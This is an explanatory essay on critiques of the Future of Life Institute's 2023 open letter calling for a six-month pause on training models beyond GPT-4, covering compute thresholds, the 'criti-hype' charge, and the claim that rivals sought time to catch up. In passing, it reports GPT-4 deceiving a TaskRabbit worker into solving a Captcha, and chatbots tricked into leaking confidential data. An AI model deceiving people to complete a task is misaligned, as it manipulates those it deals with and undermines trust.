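# Cynical readings of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause

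## What the letter asked for, who wrote it and who signed it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many critics doubted its purpose. Some thought it advertised the technology it warned about, others that signers such as Elon Musk wanted time to catch up with OpenAI, which made GPT-4, and others that nobody involved expected a pause. FLI replied that the risks were real and that it was not singling out OpenAI.

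### Training runs, and GPT-4 in March 2023

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer trains it on a large amount of data, gradually adjusting the parameters until the model's output fits that data. A training run is this process from start to finish. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word of a text, using public data such as internet pages and data it had licensed, then adjusted the model's behaviour using people's feedback on its answers.

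Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in a training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a specialised AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that GPT-4's training took roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations, though it labels the estimate low-precision. At the rated speed, that would have needed about 110,000 A100s running for a week, and more in practice, since chips rarely reach that speed.

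Compute served as a stand-in for power because the two had risen together. Researchers had found that a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls predictably as compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the relation as L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants. OpenAI fitted this curve to runs up to 10,000 times smaller than GPT-4's, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Lower loss tends to improve a model's abilities, though unevenly. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems but found other skills hard to predict.

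Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Heim and Koessler recommend it to regulators as a first filter on these grounds, but they call it a crude proxy for risk because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations and some very large models may be harmless. EU lawmakers later used compute this way in the AI Act, which sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

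OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). It took in text and images and produced text. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects it got 86.4% right, against 70.7% for the best earlier language model from another developer under the same conditions. But it scored below the fifth percentile in competitive programming, and it still made up facts. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute, citing competition and safety.

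The letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", referred to a quantity that only OpenAI knew, so everyone else had to estimate it. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief that the Future of Life Institute published in April after the letter, cites an estimate from Epoch AI that GPT-4 took about eight times the compute of the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and about seventy times that of GPT-3. If this was right, only OpenAI had reached the limit, and any other laboratory could have kept training for some time before reaching it.

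### The text

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, though most people heard of it on 29 March. The main text fills about two pages. It opens with a warning that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could be gravely dangerous, both for society and for the human race, and footnotes cite research and statements by the heads of AI laboratories. The drafters then quoted one of the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference FLI held in California in 2017. The principle is that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care. The drafters complained that nobody was doing so, and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control.

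The letter then asks four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and falsehood? Should we automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The letter adds that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In 2023, a person with no view about superhuman machines could already worry about propaganda and lost jobs, while the nonhuman minds were a prediction. Someone could sign because of the first two questions without caring about the other two, or the other way round.

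The drafters then argued that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be better justified the larger the potential effects. They cited a recent OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of compute. The drafters replied, "We agree. That point is now."

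The letter asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out the day the story broke that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause or measure a model's power. FLI gave a partial answer two days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), suggesting that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, but it did not give a figure.

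The drafters called on laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols together for designing and developing advanced AI, with outside experts auditing them. The protocols should make any system that follows them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial and a high one for a technology whose makers admitted they could not fully predict it. Research should meanwhile turn to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, among other qualities.

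A list of demands on governance comes after that, addressed to developers and policymakers jointly. They were to speed up work on at least the following:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar methods, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
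- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

Few of the measures on this list depend on the pause. A legislature could have passed a liability law while every training run continued, and in its April brief FLI recommended that governments adopt most of these measures whether or not the laboratories paused.

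The letter ends optimistically, saying that humanity could enjoy an "AI summer" in which people benefit from the systems they already have and society has a chance to adapt, instead of rushing "unprepared into a fall". It notes that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, and a footnote lists examples including human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. In the FAQ, FLI added the example of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists halted certain experiments in the 1970s, agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in 1975, and then resumed.

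FLI did not ask for a halt to AI research in general, and it said the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". It did not ask companies to withdraw existing products, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 during the pause. How long the pause should last is less clear. Six months was the minimum, and FLI conceded that the governance work would take longer. In its April brief, FLI described the request as a pause until laboratories had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which would mean the pause had no fixed end.

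### FLI and the drafters

FLI was founded in 2014. Its founders include the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In *Our mission*, it describes its purpose as steering powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks. It also works on nuclear weapons and military AI. FLI's *Finances* states that Musk paid for its first AI safety grant programme soon after the founding, and that its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who gave in 2021. It adds that FLI takes no money from companies trying to build AI that matches people in every area. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, from 31 March 2023, describes the Musk Foundation as a major donor, correcting an earlier description of it as the primary one.

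Critics also brought up FLI's ties to the ideas of existential risk and longtermism. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be among our top moral priorities, because far more people may live then than are alive now. FLI names existential risk in its mission statement and has written of what technology could do for people "yet to be born". That puts it close to longtermism, although many people care about future generations without giving them such high priority. Neither term appears in the main text of the letter.

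FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations that work on AI. According to the FAQ, the other signers learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that this included Musk. This is FLI's own account, and nothing in the reporting of the time contradicts it. The wording is therefore good evidence of what a small group of drafters thought, but rather poor evidence of what any given signer thought. FLI acknowledged that not all signers agreed with the letter completely.

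### The signers

Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on the list on 29 March, and Reuters counted more than 1,800 two days later. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the total as 27,565, and it later passed 30,000. These are FLI's own counts of signatures on an online form, and the early list included some false ones.

FLI put the best-known people at the top. In the version of 5 May the order begins:

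1. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize
2. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI
3. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell and past president of the main American association for AI research
4. Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter
5. Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple
6. Yuval Noah Harari, the historian
7. Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI
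8. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the US presidency in 2020
9. John Hopfield, a pioneer of neural networks

Two of the first eleven signatories, Mostaque and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran AI companies. Tegmark and Aguirre are listed a little further down, and the psychologist Gary Marcus and the economist Daron Acemoglu further still. But Kahn's headline puts Musk first, as does Perrigo's (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, so someone who read only the headlines would have thought the letter was Musk's.

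Few people inside the laboratories signed. When Perrigo checked, no OpenAI employee had signed, but at least four people from Google had, three of them from its AI laboratory DeepMind. One of the DeepMind signatories, the researcher Victoria Krakovna, is also a co-founder of FLI, and the letter asked her employer to stop work that it was then racing to do.

### What happened next

No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he said this to correct an early version of the letter and made no commitment. A year after the letter's publication, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up, with vast spending on infrastructure for still larger systems. He could point to new rules and summits on AI, but not to any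 limit on training.

The computing figures support his view. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about three times as many as GPT-4. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 a single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, needed less compute than its predecessor because OpenAI had put its effort into the later stages of training, where new methods gave better returns. A limit that counted only operations would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

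## The charge that the letter was hype in the form of a warning

Some of the letter's harshest critics were researchers who had spent years warning about AI themselves. They agreed with FLI that the laboratories were reckless and that governments ought to regulate them, but they objected to how the letter described the technology. They thought the drafters had repeated the companies' own story about how powerful their models were, only in a worried tone, and so had given the companies publicity that would be hard to buy. Two of the critics called the letter an example of "criti-hype", a word with a narrower meaning than exaggeration.

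### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes it as criticism that needs hype and feeds on it. The critic needs the hype because the danger exists only if the technology does what its promoters claim. Each time critics repeat that claim, even in alarm, they make it sound better established.

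One of Vinsel's examples is disinformation research. Companies that run recommendation models, the software that picks which posts, videos or advertisements a person sees online, boast that the models can change what people buy. Some disinformation researchers believed this and warned that the models could control purchases and even votes. Raji and colleagues cite several studies to argue that the models have little power to do either. They add the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy notorious for claiming to target voters by personality, whose product was "barely better than chance" at giving people the right personality scores. Critics who attacked the firm as a master manipulator were therefore repeating its sales pitch.

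Ordinary exaggeration usually comes from people with something to promote. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Criti-hype can have the same content, but it comes from an opponent. It is harder to spot because readers discount a salesman's claims about a product but have little reason to discount those of his critics.

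The definition depends on whether a claim is supported, so a critic can believe every word and still spread criti-hype. But not every sincere error is criti-hype. A researcher who tests a system, misreads the results and raises the alarm has made a mistake without borrowing anyone's marketing. Repeating a promoter's claim is not criti-hype either if the claim is true and well supported, as when a road-safety campaigner quotes a car maker's accurate figure for top speed.

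Vinsel's followers think the habit leads to bad law. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that attempt impossible tasks, gives the example of Jeff Merkley, a US senator who worried in 2021 that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. The researchers think software cannot reliably read emotions. They argue that a law built on Merkley's fear might ban the software at protests and leave employers free to reject job applicants based on its guesses. The law would also endorse the makers' claim that the product works. Writers on criti-hype call fears of this kind "wishful worries", because they can come true only if the technology works as advertised.

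Raji and colleagues backed the general suspicion with cases. From a public database of AI incidents they picked out 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which a system's failure harmed people. In one, an automated system in Michigan falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. They also called the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", nine months before the drafters asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. But the failures they describe involve products such as fraud detectors, tenant-screening tools and facial recognition, and the paper predates ChatGPT. Their cases justify asking whether any given AI product works, but they don't show what GPT-4 could do.

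### How the critics applied it to the letter

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed with the letter's drafters that misinformation, safety and the effect on workers were three of the main risks of AI. They argued that in each case the drafters had picked a speculative version of the risk and ignored one that was already hurting people.

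The drafters asked whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that the hard part for propagandists had always been reaching people, not writing falsehoods. Models able to write propaganda had been freely available for some time, and they had seen no prominent campaign that used them. They were more worried about ordinary users who trust a chatbot's plausible mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

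Kapoor and Narayanan used the word criti-hype in their discussion of jobs. They expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies well before it replaced everybody. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying the artists, and the workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. The letter cited OpenAI's own paper for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with people, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought exams designed for humans showed little about how useful a model would be at work. They wrote that the drafters portrayed the companies as "creators of otherworldly tools" by accepting the claim.

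They were gentler on the questions about nonhuman minds, granting that someone should think about the long run. But they complained that science-fiction worries had taken attention and resources from existing security problems. Users had tricked almost every chatbot into leaking confidential details. Once companies connected chatbots to email and other accounts, attackers could use them to steal personal data or spread malware, and none of this required a more powerful model.

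The dispute over propaganda is factual, and a well-documented propaganda campaign run with language models would count against Kapoor and Narayanan. Their other two pairings are matters of emphasis, since a person can worry about both underpaid workers and runaway machines. Their best point is that a pause on training new models does nothing about harm from models that companies have already released. This point applies to all three pairings and doesn't depend on how powerful AI is. It follows from the terms of the letter, because FLI had chosen to leave existing products alone.

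Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, went through the letter in a Twitter thread and called it "just dripping with AI hype", according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. She accepted that laboratories might be in an out-of-control race, but denied that anybody had developed the "digital minds" that the drafters said they were racing to build. The drafters had put both ideas in the same sentence, although the race was visible in the dates of companies' product launches and "digital minds" was a flattering description of the product.

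### The DAIR statement

Bender had also written one of the works the letter cited, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), with Timnit Gebru and others. The paper asks whether language models can be too big, and its title refers to the idea that they string words together by probability, without understanding them. On 31 March 2023 the four authors named in the letter's footnote, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied jointly through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* opens with the point that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present and follow from what people and corporations do.

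Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, including systems for tracing the source of media and watermarking it, and had made some of them themselves in 2021. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their view that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They did not mention the letter's demand for liability by name, but they asked for much the same thing, that the builders of AI systems answer for what their products put out. They also endorsed the line about not leaving decisions to unelected tech leaders, but said that academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley should not make the decisions either. They wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists, gig workers, migrants whom governments track with automated systems, and workers who develop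 post-traumatic stress from filtering what these systems produce.

One of their demands, that the law force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, has no equivalent in the letter. The drafters had asked for outside auditors and more transparent systems, but not for publication of data or designs.

The two sides largely agreed on what governments should do but disagreed about why. The four authors thought the reasons mattered because language that exaggerates what machines can do "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind the text. They argued that people then trust the output too readily and blame the machine for its mistakes when they should blame the company. Gebru went further, telling the press that one of the biggest harms from language models comes from claiming that they have human-competitive intelligence.

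The DAIR statement also said that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed three: the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. It was right about the first, since the letter did not mention the people who label data, the artists whose work went into the models, or bias. It overstated its case on the other two, because the letter did ask about propaganda and did object to tech leaders deciding everybody's future. But the letter presented these mostly as questions about what was coming, whereas DAIR saw them as things that had already happened. The critics did not fully agree among themselves. DAIR counted the flood of synthetic media as a present harm, while Kapoor and Narayanan considered its most alarming form, automated propaganda, speculative.

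### What the footnotes support

The letter opens with a warning about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and its first footnote, attached to the words "as shown by extensive research", lists twelve works. *Stochastic Parrots* comes first only because the list is alphabetical, but many readers would have taken its position as a sign of importance. Most of the others concern advanced AI, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book by FLI president Tegmark, and one by Stuart Russell, whom FLI consulted on the letter's wording.

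When researchers cited in the letter complained, Tegmark told Reuters, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." This is reasonable as a general rule about citation, but here it makes things worse, because *Stochastic Parrots* does not endorse the sentence that cites it. The paper discusses the environmental cost of large language models and the bias in them, and warns that hype misleads people about what the models can do. If "systems with human-competitive intelligence" means future machines, the paper is not about them. If it means the language models of 2021, the drafters were crediting those models with an ability that the paper denies they have.

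The letter's use of the paper can be read more charitably. The paper urged researchers to look beyond ever larger language models, and a pause on larger models fits that advice, though the reasons differ. The drafters could have cited it for the risks of scale and avoided the dispute.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a similar complaint. The letter cited a paper she had co-written on how present-day AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". But Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cited, stood by it.

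The third footnote matters more for the hype reading, because it supports the claim that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence: Early experiments with GPT-4*. Microsoft had a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), and had already built OpenAI's technology into its search engine. So the drafters supported a claim about contemporary AI systems in general with two papers about a single model, one from the company that sold it and the other from that company's main partner. Both papers had come out the same month as the letter, which gave outsiders little time to check them.

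The first footnote also includes a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated that about 19% of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. In the Los Angeles Times column, Brian Merchant quotes Dan Greene, a University of Maryland professor who thought the method was closer to prophecy than to science: "You use the new tool to tell its own fortune."

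None of this makes the claims false. Companies often know their products best, and in March 2023 few people outside OpenAI and Microsoft had been able to study GPT-4 at length. OpenAI's report also included bad results, such as GPT-4's poor performance in competitive programming, which a company writing pure advertising would have left out. But the drafters quoted the flattering results. The letter called the laboratories untrustworthy yet relied on them for its main statement about what their systems could do, and only its footnote gave readers any indication of who had written the two papers.

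### The argument, step by step

Kapoor and Narayanan's short piece contains the whole charge, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The drafters overstated what AI could do.
2. Overstatement of this kind benefits the companies that develop AI.
3. It also draws attention away from present harms.
4. So the letter serves the companies it criticises.

Merchant made the fullest case for the second premise. He asked why the head of a company would keep telling the public how frightened he was of his own product, as Sam Altman had done, and concluded that fear is good marketing when a company is selling power. He thought this marketing worked in two ways. Curious people try a service that is supposed to be dangerous, and, more important for revenue, managers at large firms buy it because they fear that competitors will. Merchant took the second idea from the historian David Noble,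 who found that this fear drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

Merchant was writing about OpenAI's own statements, so his argument covers the letter only if readers reacted to FLI's warning as they did to Altman's. That seems likely, and a warning from a non-profit, signed by Yoshua Bengio, may even be more convincing than one from a chief executive with a product to sell.

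Kapoor and Narayanan thought the letter offered companies a different benefit, a justification for secrecy. If people believe that language models are weapons for propagandists, a company has a respectable reason to keep its models closed. They pointed out that OpenAI had given this reason for revealing so little about GPT-4, and they predicted that the letter would lead companies to lock models down further. Mitchell, by contrast, told Reuters that the letter treated doubtful ideas as settled and promoted a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI". Her complaint was about an organisation's agenda, and it would hold even if no AI company profited from the letter.

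Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, stated the third premise most plainly. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she says that the focus on long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Vinsel has since made a related complaint about academics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 essay criticising scholars who speak out about harms caused by technology but spend their research time on hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet. Bender was still making the charge in 2026, by then against the AI companies' own warnings. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her on a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

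The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises, because the letter also asked for things that would have hurt OpenAI a great deal: a halt to its most important work, outside audits, and legal liability. A critic has to add that the benefits to the company outweighed the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan called a pause a "feel-good" measure, which suggests how they would defend that premise. If nobody was ever going to act on the demands, the companies got the flattering description without the burdens.

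None of these steps requires anyone at FLI to have acted in bad faith, since earnest drafters could have had the same effect. In Computing's summary, critics thought the letter favoured the dominant companies "inadvertently or otherwise". Narayanan came nearer to alleging intent in a tweet that Techdirt quotes. He called worries about losing control valid but wrote that they had been "repeatedly strategically deployed" to divert attention from present harms, without saying by whom. Merchant did allege a deliberate strategy, but he attributed it to OpenAI. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, describes a movement of believers. On Torres's account, longtermists first promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that matches people at almost any task, as humanity's saviour. Billionaires and companies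 took up the idea, and the longtermists then panicked at how fast the technology was advancing. If so, FLI's circle would be partly responsible for the race, but its alarm would not be a pretence.

### FLI's replies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the charge of hype in its FAQ, published on the same day as the DAIR statement. FLI repeated that current systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks" and added that AGI was possible and might come sooner than many people expected. It called this second claim an assumption and conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." The letter contained no such concession. If it had, critics could still have disputed the drafters' judgement, but would have found it harder to accuse the drafters of passing on a sales pitch.

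For readers who still thought AGI was hype, FLI offered three cases that did not depend on AGI. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could generate new biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented how GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. And a man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. His death is clearly a present harm, and close to what Kapoor and Narayanan meant about people relying too much on chatbots. The TaskRabbit story has the same weakness as the third footnote, since it comes from OpenAI's own account of its model. Merchant would presumably have called it more frightening advertising, though a company that tests its product and publishes an embarrassing result is also doing what safety campaigners ask.

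How far evidence can settle the first premise depends on what "overstated" means. The claim about tasks in 2023 can be tested, even though the drafters never specified which tasks they meant. The questions about nonhuman minds are harder to test, because "might eventually" allows for almost any outcome. "Overstated" could also mean either false or unsupported at the time. The 2024 definition of hype uses the second meaning, so under it the drafters could have been guilty of hype in 2023 even if they later turned out to be right.

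FLI's FAQ contains no reply to the second premise. Its closest remark is that the laboratories would probably welcome a pause but felt pressure from competitors, which concerns what the companies wanted, not how much they gained from the publicity. Sales, investment and lobbying records are relevant, but ChatGPT was already famous when the letter came out, and it is close to impossible to separate the letter's effect from everything else that made people talk about AI that spring.

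FLI rejected the third premise. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it answered "Absolutely not" and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour, weapons and environmental damage. It said it had supported the EU's AI Act, a US government framework for managing AI risk, and the Federal Trade Commission's action on misleading claims about AI. Its support for the commission's action counts against the hype reading, since the commission was warning companies against the kind of exaggeration FLI was accused of spreading. FLI also said that concern for present harms and concern for future ones were "not mutually exclusive".

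This is a fair answer to anyone who doubted that FLI cared about present harms. But the critics were concerned with other people's attention, and an organisation can care about discrimination and still publish a letter that draws it away from discrimination. Someone could test whether the letter did so by counting news stories, bills and research grants on present harms before and after March 2023. The count might just as easily favour FLI, because people frightened about AI in general may also pay more attention to its existing faults. Kapoor and Narayanan assume that attention is limited when they say these worries had "sucked up the oxygen".

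## The charge that rivals of OpenAI wanted time to catch up

Some critics thought the letter was meant to hold OpenAI back. They said companies that had fallen behind wanted the leader to pause so they could catch up, and that concern for safety gave them a respectable way to ask. This charge is hard to reconcile with the charge that the letter was hype that helped OpenAI, because a pause that really slowed the company would have hurt it far more than the free advertising helped. A critic can make both charges by saying that nobody was ever going to pause, but then the letter was a poor way for rivals to gain time.

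### Who made the charge

Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, made the fullest version of this argument in a blog post on 30 March 2023, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. He accepted that the drafters were right about several risks, including job losses and misinformation, but objected to the threshold they chose. Because most people considered GPT-4 the most powerful model in existence, he argued, a ban on anything stronger "photographs OpenAI's offering" and lets other companies improve theirs until they match it. He noted that many of those companies appeared among the signers' affiliations. If the drafters truly wanted to reduce the risks, they could have set a much lower threshold that also covered the companies that needed time, which were "now conveniently excluded". He also wanted a longer pause, because he thought no democracy could pass the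 requested laws within six months.

Ben Parr, who writes the newsletter The AI Analyst, focused on who had signed the letter. Musk was working on a competitor to ChatGPT, according to The Information, and would benefit if his chief rival had to pause. Parr added that researchers at Google and DeepMind had also signed, at a time when Google's chatbot Bard was much weaker than ChatGPT.

One signer, commenting on an effective altruism forum, shared a magazine article about Musk's history with OpenAI. The article argued that Musk had been happy with fast AI development while he was paying for it, and wanted a pause only after he had left OpenAI and it had become the front-runner. The signer guessed, with a wide margin of error, that this motive accounted for perhaps 20% of the impetus for the letter. The figure was an estimate of one cause's share among several, not the probability that the letter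 was a trick. The signer did not think this motive was the most likely explanation and had signed anyway, judging that the letter did more good than harm. Even 20% may be too high, because the article relied on Reuters' early description of the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary funder, which Reuters later corrected.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, made the charge twice. In a spring 2023 interview, reported in TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*, he said that some of the call was less well intentioned, "like 'Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up'". In July Musk announced his new company, xAI, and Hoffman said he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause "while you're trying to accelerate your own effort". In *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, Metz and McBride (2023) quote this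 remark and point out that Hoffman had himself co-founded an AI company, Inflection AI, and had sat on OpenAI's board. As a former OpenAI director he might want to defend the company, but as a founder of a company that trailed it he stood to gain from a pause. He said he opposed the pause because larger models had so far been easier to align with what people want, so slowing down would make AI less safe.

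These critics made claims of different strengths. The strong version of the catch-up reading is that FLI produced the letter to give OpenAI's rivals time. The weak version is that some signers had this in mind when they signed. Hoffman and Parr argued for the weak version. Spinellis came close to the strong one, since "conveniently" suggests that somebody arranged for rivals to benefit, though he never said who. The forum comment falls in between, where a rival's grievance is one of several causes. Evidence about Musk's plans bears directly on the weak version but only indirectly on the strong one, which needs evidence about the people who wrote the letter.

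### What a limit at GPT-4 does to a race

Both versions depend on the same mechanism. A limit set at the leader's newest model stops the leader first, because any bigger model it trains will exceed it. A follower can keep training bigger models until it reaches the leader's present level.

How much the leader loses depends on when it was going to start its next big run. Suppose the followers are L months behind, the pause lasts P months, and the leader had planned to begin its next run k months after the pause starts. The leader can then begin at month k or month P, whichever comes later. The pause costs it max(0, P − k) months, and its lead shrinks by that amount. With a lead of 12 months and a pause of 6, the results are:

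| Months until the leader's next run (k) | Delay to the leader (months) | Lead after the pause (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 |

The leader loses half its lead if it was about to start a training run that the pause forbids, but it loses nothing if it had planned to spend those six months preparing anyway.

The example assumes that followers obey the limit too. This doesn't affect the table, where nobody reaches the leader's level within six months, but it matters for a closer rival. A company three months behind would reach the leader's level halfway through the pause and then have to wait. If the leader had been ready to start its next training run when the pause began, both companies would start theirs on the same day. A pause that everyone obeys can therefore erase a lead, but it cannot put a follower ahead.

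The example also assumes that the leader keeps buying chips, collecting data and running small experiments during the pause, so that it can start its next large run as soon as the pause ends. The letter allowed all of this. But engineers also learn from large runs, and if OpenAI needed the results of one run to design the next, the delay would have been longer than the formula gives.

The same arithmetic applies to the changes Spinellis wanted. Suppose the limit had been low enough to stop OpenAI's rivals immediately. If OpenAI had been ready to start its next run, everyone would have lost six months and its lead would have stayed at 12. If OpenAI had no run planned for six months, the lower limit would have stopped only its rivals, and its lead would have grown to 18. A longer pause with the limit left at GPT-4 would have helped the rivals more, since a 12-month pause would have erased OpenAI's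 entire lead if it had been ready to start. Spinellis took the short pause and the high limit as signs of bad faith, but someone who wanted to help OpenAI's rivals would have kept the high limit and asked for a much longer pause.

### When was OpenAI going to start its next run?

The drafters seem to have believed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Wired's report from the day the story broke, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quoted an earlier draft of the letter that asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company was not training GPT-5. By that evening Wired had changed its story to match the final text and noted that the draft contained an error.

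The deleted words are better evidence for the catch-up reading than anything Spinellis had, because they name one company's next product and describe a training run that a pause would have stopped at once. But they fit FLI's own account equally well, since someone who thought an untested and more dangerous model was already in training would also have had good reason to mention it.

Sam Altman answered the letter on 13 April, speaking by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he called the letter "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and said of GPT-5, "We are not and won't for some time." According to Gizmodo, he added that in this sense the letter was "sort of silly". He was more exact on 16 May, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six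 months (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). In June he still said OpenAI was "nowhere close" to GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, which ran to the middle of November. That was seven and a half months after the letter became public at the end of March. If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI could have agreed to a six-month pause on the day the letter came out without delaying GPT-5.

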